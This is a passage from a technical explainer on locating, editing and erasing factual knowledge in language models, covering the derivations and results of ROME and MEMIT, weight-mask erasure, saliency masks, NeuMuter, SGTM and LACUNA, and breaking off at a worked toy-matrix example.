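$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \; + \; D_{KL}\!\left(P_{m:=z}\left[x \mid p'\right] \,\big\|\, P\left[x \mid p'\right]\right)$$

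The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$ a high probability after the prompt $p$, again with different texts in front. The second term compares the model's predictions with and without the replacement on the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a". It keeps the model from forgetting that the Space Needle is a tower, a problem Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". The search takes at most 20 steps, doesn't change the weights, and produces $v_*$.

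### Deriving the update

What remains is a standard problem in linear algebra. Suppose first that the original matrix $W$ is already the best memory for the old pairs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The new matrix should minimise the same error, but it must also satisfy $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, builds this condition into the function to minimise:

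$$L(\hat W, \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes $V K^T$. With $C = KK^T$, this leaves

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$$

Multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$, and using the fact that $C$ is symmetric, gives the update:

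$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now, and the denominator is a single number. The whole change is one column vector times one row vector, which is what "rank-one" means.

The old values $V$ have dropped out, which is fortunate because nobody has a list of the facts a model learned in training. Only $C$ remains, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while processing Wikipedia text. The keys came from all kinds of tokens, not just names.

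ROME's formula doesn't depend on $W$ being the best memory for a particular set of pairs, which training may not make it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula by minimising $\lVert \hat W K - W K\rVert^2$, the change in the layer's output on the old keys, under the same condition on the new one. The formula therefore only needs the old outputs to be worth keeping and $C$ to have an inverse. For GPT-2 XL, the inverse requires at least 6,400 independent keys, which a sample of 100,000 easily provides.

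The matrix $C$ determines where in the layer the change goes. Multiplying the update by any other key $k$ gives the change in the layer's output for that key:

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every input receives the same correction, scaled by a factor that is 1 for the subject's own key and should be close to 0 for unrelated text.

A layer with two neurons shows how $C$ achieves this. Suppose that neuron 1 is active in all sorts of text, neuron 2 is rarely active, and the subject activates both equally:

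$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The column of neuron 2 receives 99% of the correction and the column of neuron 1 only 1%, so the edit has almost no effect on a text that activates only neuron 1. If ROME ignored $C$ and used $k_*$ alone, each column would receive half, and the total squared disturbance to the old keys would be about 25 times as large.

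### Why ROME is not a neuron-level method

In ROME, no single column of the matrix holds a fact's value. When Meng and colleagues introduce the associative memory, they note that it "differs from Geva et al.'s per-neuron view". The method is still easy to mistake for a neuron-level one. The paper's abstract even describes tracing as a way of identifying decisive "neuron activations", although the experiment restores whole vectors.

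ROME's update changes neuron $i$'s column by $\Lambda$ times the $i$-th entry of $C^{-1}k_*$. All columns therefore move along the same direction by different amounts, and nothing in the method sets most of those amounts to zero. As the two-neuron example shows, the neurons that are most active for the subject don't necessarily change the most. The largest changes could fall on just a few columns if $C^{-1}k_*$ had only a few large entries, but ROME doesn't optimize for this. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues again contrast their approach with methods that change "sparse sets of neurons".

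### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 CounterFact records, starting from the unedited GPT-2 XL for each record. One of the other editors was MEND, which trains a second network to convert gradients into weight changes.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
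| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Most of the methods could insert the new answer, but only ROME combined good generalization with good specificity. ROME did slightly better in GPT-J, scoring 99.1 for generalization and 78.9 for specificity.

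The knowledge-neuron method barely improved on the unedited model. This result is weaker evidence for the whole-matrix view than it seems, because the comparison was somewhat unfair. Dai and colleagues had developed their method for BERT, and Meng and colleagues ran another group's reimplementation with its default settings. FiNE later did far better by editing a few columns.

In free text, models edited with ROME added details that fit the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and, on another prompt, that he invented the first vaccine. The edited model still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, the same mistake the unedited model had made. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from capped fine-tuning for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more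 likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent.

The paper acknowledges that an edited model invents plausible details that fit the new fact but have no basis in evidence, and the vaccine is also an example of this.

Meng and colleagues also note that ROME edits only one fact at a time, and they meant it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way of updating them. They add that each edit works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

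Whether the good scores also confirm that tracing found the place where the fact was stored is a separate dispute.

### Thousands of edits with MEMIT

MEMIT removes the first of these limits. With many new facts at once, Meng and colleagues dropped the requirement that each key must produce its new value exactly. Old and new pairs now contribute to one total error, and the best matrix is a compromise between them. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old keys and values and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. The new matrix $W + \Delta$ has to satisfy

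$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = V_0K_0^T + V_1K_1^T$$

Subtracting $WK_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$, as in ROME's derivation, gives

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

Here $R$ contains the correction for each new fact, and $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$ represents the old memories, again estimated from Wikipedia. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the old memories. A higher $\lambda$ better protects the model's existing behaviour but makes the edits less effective. The paper uses $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J.

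Although their formulas look different, MEMIT and ROME make the same edit for a single new fact, except that MEMIT's is a little weaker. With $C = \mathbb{E}[kk^T]$ and $s = k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$, the MEMIT formula simplifies to ROME's change multiplied by $s/(\lambda + s)$.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, in GPT-J layers 3 to 8. An optimiser first finds a vector $z_i$ that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the residual stream $h_i^L$ at the last subject token in layer $L$, the highest of the six. The gap $z_i - h_i^L$ is what the edit has to supply. MEMIT then goes through the layers from the bottom up and asks layer $l$ to add

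$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

MEMIT assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3. This change affects all later layers, so MEMIT runs the model again before assigning a fifth of the remaining gap to layer 4, and so on until layer 8 gets whatever is left. The method relies on the residual stream being a sum, so that six small additions can add up to one large one.

Meng and colleagues tested this with 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

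| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

ROME's scores are what one would get by choosing at random between the old answer and the new one. It worked well for up to 10 edits but was already getting worse at 32. MEMIT kept its efficacy and fluency but lost about ten points of specificity, so the 10,000 edits did affect neighbouring facts. Its scores were slightly lower in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX (97.2, 82.2 and 70.8). The group also tested MEMIT on true facts. It inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. On a set of 289 stars, it raised GPT-J's accuracy at naming each star's constellation from 53%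 to 86%.

Gupta and colleagues show that spreading edits over layers explains only part of this success. They ran both methods on a single layer, using a more stable implementation of ROME, and made one edit at a time. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had an overall score of 89.57 and MEMIT 89.51. In GPT-J, both scored 92.34. With all edits in one layer, MEMIT could still handle batches of 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. In Llama-2 7B the limit was 256, and spreading the edits didn't help beyond that. They also derived a batch version of ROME that keeps the exact condition for each new fact. It handled up to 10,000 edits with results similar to MEMIT's.

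One output matrix can hold thousands of new associations, at least in some models, which supports the view that the matrix can act as a general store for pairs of vectors. It is weaker evidence about how training stored the original facts. These edits were also made in single batches, and repeated rounds of editing can still make a model collapse, a problem that later methods such as AlphaEdit address.

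### Several facts about one subject

The key depends on the subject and the words before it. In a left-to-right model, the relation usually comes after the subject, so "John Smith plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" have the same key. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) point out in *MEMIT-Merge* that this causes a conflict when one batch contains both, because a matrix can't turn one key into two different values. ROME's exact condition would then have no solution, and MEMIT's least-squares formula gives something like the average of the two values, which may express neither fact properly.

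They built a dataset of 100 facts about a single John Smith and a second one with the same relations and objects but a different subject for each fact. MEMIT inserted practically every fact in the second dataset, but its success rate on the John Smith facts dropped sharply at two facts and fell below 50% at ten. For all 100 John Smith facts, it was 30% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 27% in GPT-J and 38% in Llama-3 8B. Fine-tuning did about equally well on both datasets, so the John Smith facts weren't harder to learn.

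To fix this, Dong and colleagues searched for one value that gives correct outputs for all the facts about a subject. This raised the three figures to 55%, 51% and 71%. The results suggest that one value can carry many properties, as originally hypothesized, but that fitting 100 of them into one value is difficult.

Shared keys also help explain the weakness Pan and colleagues found, where editing the Soviet Union's language also changed its capital. The edited layer produces the new value whenever the model processes "Soviet Union", whatever the question. Only later attention can select the right property. The search for the value includes just one safeguard, the prompt "Soviet Union is a".

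### Does the edit change a concept or a name?

The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* begins with the statement that "knowing differs from saying". Someone who knows a fact can use it in different contexts, and the page presents ROME's edits as meeting this standard. Critics objected that the edit attaches to the words of the subject's name rather than to the thing it names.

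They can point to simple examples. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gives directions to the tower that lead past the Colosseum. But it completes "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and it still says the famous tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that makes French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model says French when the prompt names him but Spanish when the prompt calls him "the founder of Amazon".

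ROME's formula predicts at least the first failure. The edit affects a prompt only to the extent that $k_*^T C^{-1} k$ is large for some key $k$ in it. A prompt that never mentions the Eiffel Tower probably doesn't produce such a key, so the edited matrix acts on it almost exactly as the original did. CounterFact's generalization score doesn't detect this failure, because its rewordings rephrase the relation but keep the subject's name.

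Other benchmarks do change the name. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) takes a subject's other names from WikiData and checks whether the new fact holds under each. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses a similar test, with synonyms from GPT-4 where WikiData has no entry. It also tests the reverse relation. If an edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, the model should name Nebaioth as Babur's son. Such tests are still in use. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), an edit changes the name of the musician Prince's sibling, and the new answer should also appear for "Prince Roger Nelson" and "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

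The results support a weaker form of the objection. In Pan and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3 8B, ROME produced the new answer under other names for the subject about three quarters of the time, far more often than the unedited model. An edit attached to a string of tokens would hardly carry over to other names. The network computes the key after attention has combined the parts of the name, so two names for one person can produce similar keys. But ROME still failed about a quarter of the time, and FiNE, which doesn't tie its edit to the subject's key, did better.

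The position of the key also matters a great deal. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that when ROME took its key from the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original question and from 68.4% to 23.6% on rewordings. MEMIT's accuracy fell similarly. An editor of this kind therefore needs a sentence with a clearly marked subject, which a paragraph of ordinary text may not have.

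Meng and colleagues reasonably reply that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so editing one leaves the other unchanged. They make the same point in the MEMIT paper about "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". If that is right, the failure to change the reverse direction reflects how language models store facts more than a fault in ROME. But a "fact" in this research is then narrower than what people usually mean by the word, and someone who wants to correct a model has to find and edit each version of the fact.

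That defense is weaker for descriptions such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", since the direction of the fact is the same and only the wording of the subject differs. A plausible explanation is that the model identifies Prince too late. It has to work out who the description refers to before it can look up his sibling, and it may finish doing so only in layers above the edited one. The edited matrix would then never receive Prince's key, and the model would recall the sibling through weights that the edit didn't change.

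## The view that a fact depends on a scattered set of weights

ROME replaces an old answer by writing a new one, whereas parameter-masking erasure only deletes weights. It searches for individual weights, anywhere in the upper half of the network, whose deletion leaves the model unable to give the old answer. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a limited subset of a model's weights encodes any given fact the model can express.

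Their facts are more general than the location of the Space Needle. Some come from WordNet, a database of word meanings ("A chart is a map"), and others from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge ("A fruit can be eaten"). Each mask has to erase a group of 11 to 40 related facts, so the results apply to groups rather than single facts.

### Training a mask

Let $m_i = 1$ mark the weight $\theta_i$ for deletion and $m_i = 0$ mark it as kept. The remaining model has the weights

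$$\theta' = (1 - m) \odot \theta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The original weights stay frozen, and only the mask changes. In GPT-2 small, the search covered the attention and feed-forward matrices in the top six of the 12 layers, which hold about 42.5 million weights.

Nobody can try every combination of 42.5 million deletions. Gradient descent doesn't work directly either, because it makes small adjustments and $m_i$ can only jump between 0 and 1. Bayazit and colleagues therefore gave each weight an adjustable number $l_i$ and converted it into a score between 0 and 1:

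$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are freshly drawn random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how close the scores come to either end of the range. The noise makes the search try deletions that it would otherwise miss. Because the noise follows the logistic distribution, the score exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly $\sigma(l_i)$. Raising $l_i$ therefore makes the mask more likely to delete the weight. This probability starts at 0.45 for every weight.

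Using the scores themselves as the mask would cause a problem. A score of 0.3 would shrink a weight by 30% without deleting it, and the optimiser could suppress the facts by shrinking millions of weights a little. A trick called the straight-through estimator avoids this:

$$m_i = \left[\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.5) - s_i\right]_{\text{detach}} + s_i$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.5)$ is 1 if the score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. "Detach" means that the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. When the model runs, the two $s_i$ cancel, so $m_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The gradient used to update $l_i$ comes only from the last $s_i$, which has a nonzero slope. This is the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the model computes, but the approximation is good enough to train a mask.

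### The four loss terms

The optimiser minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

Write $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the original model's predictions after the text $x$ and $p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)$ for those of the remaining model. The suppression term, computed on the target facts, is

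$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = D_{KL}\!\left(U \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. After "A chart is a", the model should therefore give every possible next token the same probability.

Two more terms protect everything else. Both have the form

$$D_{KL}\!\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

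and penalise any change in the model's predictions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$ applies this to control facts, 9,751 from WordNet or 5,455 from ConceptNet, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}$ applies it to ordinary Wikipedia text. The last term is the expected share of weights that the mask deletes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(l_i)$$

Its coefficient $\lambda$ starts at 2 and rises to 3 during the second half of training, which pushes the search towards smaller masks.

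### What the deletions do

Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which should rise for the target facts and stay the same for everything else. The figures for GPT-2 small are averages over seven groups of WordNet facts and three groups of ConceptNet facts, with three random seeds each. The figures for the larger models cover three WordNet groups, with two seeds each.

| Model and facts | Maskable weights kept (%) | Target perplexity before | Change on target facts | Same, random mask | Change on control facts | Change on ordinary text |
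|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WordNet | 98.6 | 162.4 | +590.9 | +24.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-2 small, ConceptNet | 99.1 | 429.0 | +636.4 | +21.0 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, WordNet | 96.4 | 97.0 | +255.6 | +32.1 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-2 large, WordNet | 98.2 | 101.1 | +5,779.9 | +6.8 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, WordNet | 99.3 | 75.4 | +536.5 | +1.6 | +3.2 | 0.0 |

On the WordNet facts, a mask for GPT-2 small deletes about 600,000 weights. Deleting the same number at random hardly affects the target facts and does more damage elsewhere than the mask does, raising perplexity by 14.6 on the control facts and by 2.2 on ordinary text. So it matters which weights the mask selects.

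The perplexities make the erasure look more complete than it is. GPT-2 small predicted these facts poorly even before the deletions, when the right answer ranked about 45th on average. Afterwards it ranked about 366th. A typical right answer kept about a third of its probability. The averages also depend heavily on a few groups. In GPT-2 small, perplexity rose by 2,216.9 for facts about "magnitude" but by only 62.3 for facts about "building". Without the "magnitude" group, the WordNet average would be about 320. In GPT-2 medium, one of the two runs on the "communication" group failed completely, and perplexity fell by 2.5.

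The test for side effects also has a gap, because Bayazit and colleagues removed every control fact that shared a subject or an object with a target fact. This keeps the mask from learning about the targets through the controls, but it also removes the close neighbours that CounterFact uses to test specificity. If a mask for "A chart is a map" also made the model forget that an atlas is a map, the control facts would not reveal it.

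The effect carries over to 20 other wordings, where deletion raised perplexity on three groups of target facts by between 492 and 916. This is an increase of only about a fifth, because GPT-2 small's perplexity on target facts in these wordings already averaged 3,231 before any deletion.

### What happens without each loss term

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search without some of the terms, using three groups of facts and two seeds.

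| Loss | Maskable weights kept (%) | Change on target facts | Change on control facts | Change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 98.6 | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| No suppression | 99.5 | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| No control facts | 99.8 | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| No ordinary text | 99.2 | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

The third row shows that without the control facts, a mask that deletes just 0.2% of the weights destroys the model's ability to complete almost any sentence of this type, while perplexity on ordinary text hardly changes. Apparently, the easiest way to suppress a few facts is to break something that all such facts need. The mask becomes selective only because the loss penalises damage to other facts, much as TNF-DA needed extra training prompts to protect similar subjects.

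Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, where they trained weight masks to delete passages that a model had memorised word for word. In Pythia 2.8B, a mask trained without a loss term for other text reduced the share of test passages the model could recite from 53.5% to 9.9%, but raised perplexity on other text from 22.0 to 30.1. With the term, recitation fell to 9.1% and perplexity rose only to 23.0. In Pythia 6.9B, a mask trained with the term reduced recitation from 89.3% to 6.5% and raised perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7. The approach therefore works in models several times larger than GPT-2 XL, at least for memorised passages.

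### Where the deleted weights are

The masks for GPT-2 small were densest in the attention modules, especially in layers 7 and 12, and often concentrated on a few attention heads. Based on work on knowledge neurons and ROME, one would expect most of the masked weights to be in the feed-forward layers. But a mask selects weights whose deletion disrupts an answer, which can include weights that only carry the answer from one position to another.

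No mask deleted a complete row or column of a matrix, so every neuron kept some of its weights. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that this counters a "prevailing view" that interventions have to change neurons. They cite Dai and colleagues and Meng and colleagues for that view, but neither group holds it.

The finding counts against the strict claim that suppressing a fact requires switching off whole neurons, but it isn't surprising. A column of the output matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 weights, and the sparsity term penalises every deletion. Deleting all 768 would bring little benefit if removing a few of the largest eliminates nearly all of the neuron's effect. Counting how many weights each neuron lost would be a better test of whether the deletions cluster on particular neurons. Masks over whole neurons did more damage to the control facts, and *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025)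 also reports much better results from deleting single weights than from deleting neurons.

### Different masks for the same facts

Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts from three random seeds and got largely different masks. Of the weights deleted by at least one mask, only 3.7% were deleted by all three. The overlap was higher, at 10% to 12%, in the output matrix of the last attention module.

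This overlap is still far more than chance, since three random sets that each contained 1.2% of the weights would share almost none. However, masks for three different groups of facts, trained from the same seed, overlapped by practically the same amount, 3.56%. The shared weights therefore seem to have little to do with the particular facts.

Combining the masks supports this:

| Weights deleted | Maskable weights kept (%) | Change on target facts | Change on control facts | Change on ordinary text |
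|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 98.8 | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Weights in any of the three masks | 96.9 | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| Weights in at least two masks | 99.5 | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Weights in all three masks | 99.9 | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

Normally, one would trust the weights that several runs agree on. Here, deleting those weights has almost no effect on the target facts, while deleting the union suppresses the facts about five times as strongly as a single mask does. (The paper's table for masks of different groups of facts has exactly the same numbers in every cell, so one of the two is presumably a copying error.)

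Spare copies of a fact can't explain this result. If GPT-2 held three copies, each enough to produce the answer, deleting one would make little difference, as Chen and colleagues found for their pairs of substitute neurons. But each of these masks suppresses the facts on its own.

More plausibly, an answer depends on many more weights than one mask deletes, and each run's mask covers a different subset of them. Deleting the union of the masks then does more damage because it removes more of these weights.

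Another possibility is that the deletions themselves act as an edit. Setting a weight to zero changes a neuron's output, and an optimiser choosing among 42.5 million weights can probably find many combinations of small changes that make a dozen answers less likely and cancel out elsewhere. Sakarvadia and colleagues based their masks on earlier work that found functional subnetworks inside randomly initialised networks just by training a mask, so choosing which weights to delete can produce functions that the network never learned.

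Two observations fit this second explanation. Each mask alone barely changes perplexity on the control facts, but the union raises it by 44.9, about as much as deleting the same number of random weights. When Bayazit and colleagues gradually restored deleted weights, perplexity on the control facts and on ordinary text rose before returning to normal, apparently because some deletions had been compensating for damage done by others. They attribute this to slight overfitting to the control data, which may be the same explanation.

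The two explanations can both be partly true, and under either one, the phrase "the subnetwork for a fact" is misleading. A mask identifies one set of weights whose removal suppresses the fact, and another run would identify a mostly different set. The experiments support the claim that deleting a small share of the weights is enough to suppress a group of facts, but not the stronger hypothesis that a small, definite set of weights encodes those facts.

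Bayazit and colleagues tested whether their masks were fragile by deleting a few more weights at random. The answers didn't come back, which suggests that the suppression doesn't depend on a precise balance of weights. But the test doesn't show that theirs is the only set of weights whose removal would suppress those answers.

### Different masks for different questions

Even for the same fact, the weights that matter depend on the question format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, adapted the mask to whole neurons and attention heads in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained a separate mask for each fact in each question format, such as open, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The loss penalised damage to the same fact in other formats and to other facts in the same format.

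On facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, a mask reduced accuracy in its own format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Each new mask had to avoid the components used by earlier masks for the same fact, but the masks shared almost no components even without this rule.

Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the selected components carry the fact, which deletion alone can't show. They replaced the subject's name with a placeholder and then restored the selected components' activations from a normal run. This recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. It is better evidence than deletion alone, but the restored activations may include information that other components had retrieved earlier. The researchers caution that a selected set may not fully encode the fact, and they leave open how many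 such sets exist for each fact.

An erasure that works in one format may therefore leave the fact available in another, and the smallest mask that passes a test may not erase the most. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), masks limited to components selected by causal tracing reduced accuracy on basketball players to zero in the original format. Masks limited to components that the researchers chose by analysing the model's mechanism needed many more deletions, but only these masks also erased the facts in multiple-choice questions.

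### Masks that limit fine-tuning

Other researchers use the word "masking" for methods that work quite differently. (Weight masks have other uses too: *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) uses one to reverse knowledge edits.)

A saliency mask doesn't delete anything. It determines which weights a later round of fine-tuning may change. The best-known example is SalUn, a method from 2024 that can make an image classifier forget a class such as cats. It first computes the gradient $g$ of the model's loss on the cat pictures and selects the weights with the largest gradients:

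$$m_i = \mathbb{1}\!\left(|g_i| \ge \text{threshold}\right)$$

It then trains the model to give the cat pictures random wrong labels and the other pictures their correct ones, while changing only the selected weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla \mathcal{L})$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each training step. The selected weights can take any new value, so the final model depends on this training as well as on the mask. *SPARE* (2026) uses a similar mask to restrict a low-rank update.

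Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether the choice of weights matters. They ran the same training on a ten-class image classifier with SalUn's mask, with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. In all three cases, the model stopped predicting the forgotten class. They then used five example pictures to try to recognise that class from the model's internal features. This worked for 93.2% of pictures with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with a random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a model that had never seen the class.

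They found that about 92% of the gradient's energy (its squared size) was in the late layers before any mask was applied, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network. A class's saliency mask also overlapped about as much with other classes' masks as with a mask computed from the pictures to be kept. These results come from image classifiers and may not carry over to facts in language models. But they show that a method can suppress an output even if its mask doesn't isolate anything specific, so it is important to compare the mask with a random one.

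### Masks that turn neurons down

NeuMuter, which Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, gives each feed-forward neuron one trainable mask value between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i\, a_i\, w_i$$

The first term in the mask's training objective raises the model's loss on the passages to forget. A second term keeps predictions stable on altered copies of those passages, in which BERT has replaced some words. These copies share the grammar and general content of the originals but not the exact wording, so the term protects neurons that the model would need for any similar text. A third term limits how many neurons the mask silences.

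After training, NeuMuter selects about 1% of the neurons and multiplies each one's output by its mask value. It doesn't set all of these outputs to zero, because the neurons are also active on unrelated text. Multiplying each selected column $w_i$ by $m_i$ would have the same effect, so the method permanently changes whole neurons.

When Hou and colleagues used NeuMuter to remove 256 passages from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, accuracy on unrelated classification tasks fell by about 1%. A method that pushed the model's weights directly away from the passages reduced its performance at generating text by 22.92%. NeuMuter sometimes left the passages slightly easier to extract than such methods did. Hou and colleagues argue that this isn't a disadvantage, since the other methods tend to forget too much and produce repetitive text.

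### Masks that decide where a model learns

All these methods have to find the relevant weights after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid the search by choosing a place for a topic before the model learns it. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for material the developer may want to remove.

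During training, the whole model makes predictions on text labelled as belonging to the topic, but the gradients update only the reserved weights. On some of the text labelled as unrelated, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The whole model trains normally on the remaining text. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

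Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. At the same performance on other topics, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. This is possible because filtering out those articles leaves in the biology that appears in articles on other topics.

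The removal was also fairly durable. Restoring the original performance took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology text, compared with 13 million when the topic had been removed with RMU, a method applied after training. SGTM's main drawback is that training takes about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Not every text needed a correct label. In another experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a small bilingual model but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The part of the model that remained had learned only as much Spanish as a normal model would from about 965,000 tokens. Once labelled text has trained the reserved weights on a topic, unlabelled text on that topic mostly updates the same weights. The largest model in these experiments was tiny by today's standards, so it is unknown whether this also happens in models of current size.

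SGTM confines a topic to whole neurons and heads, but gradient masks can also confine facts to scattered weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. They divided the invented people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the maskable weights. The models learned many of the details. Neither result shows which arrangement ordinary training produces.

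Because the location is known in advance, LACUNA can test whether an erasure method changes the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows a stronger sign of change than one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. On e-mail addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method given the correct weights to change scored 0.915, and the addresses were harder to recover afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues didn't test a deletion mask like that of Bayazit and colleagues. Such a test would show whether masks from different seeds agree more when the facts occupy a definite set of weights.

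## The three operations applied to the same small matrix

Studies of knowledge neurons, rank-one edits and weight masks have used different models, facts and scores, so their results are hard to compare directly. Applying all three operations to the same fact in a matrix small enough to work out by hand shows exactly what each one changes.

Suppose a feed-forward layer has three neurons and writes only two numbers, a score for the word "Paris" and a score for the word "city". Its output matrix is

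$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row produces the Paris score, the bottom row produces the city score, and each column belongs to one neuron. Fact A has the key $k_A = (1,1,0)$, so it activates neurons 1 and 2. Fact B has the key $k_B = (0,1,1)$, so it activates neurons 2 and 3. The layer's outputs are

$$W k_A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W k_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

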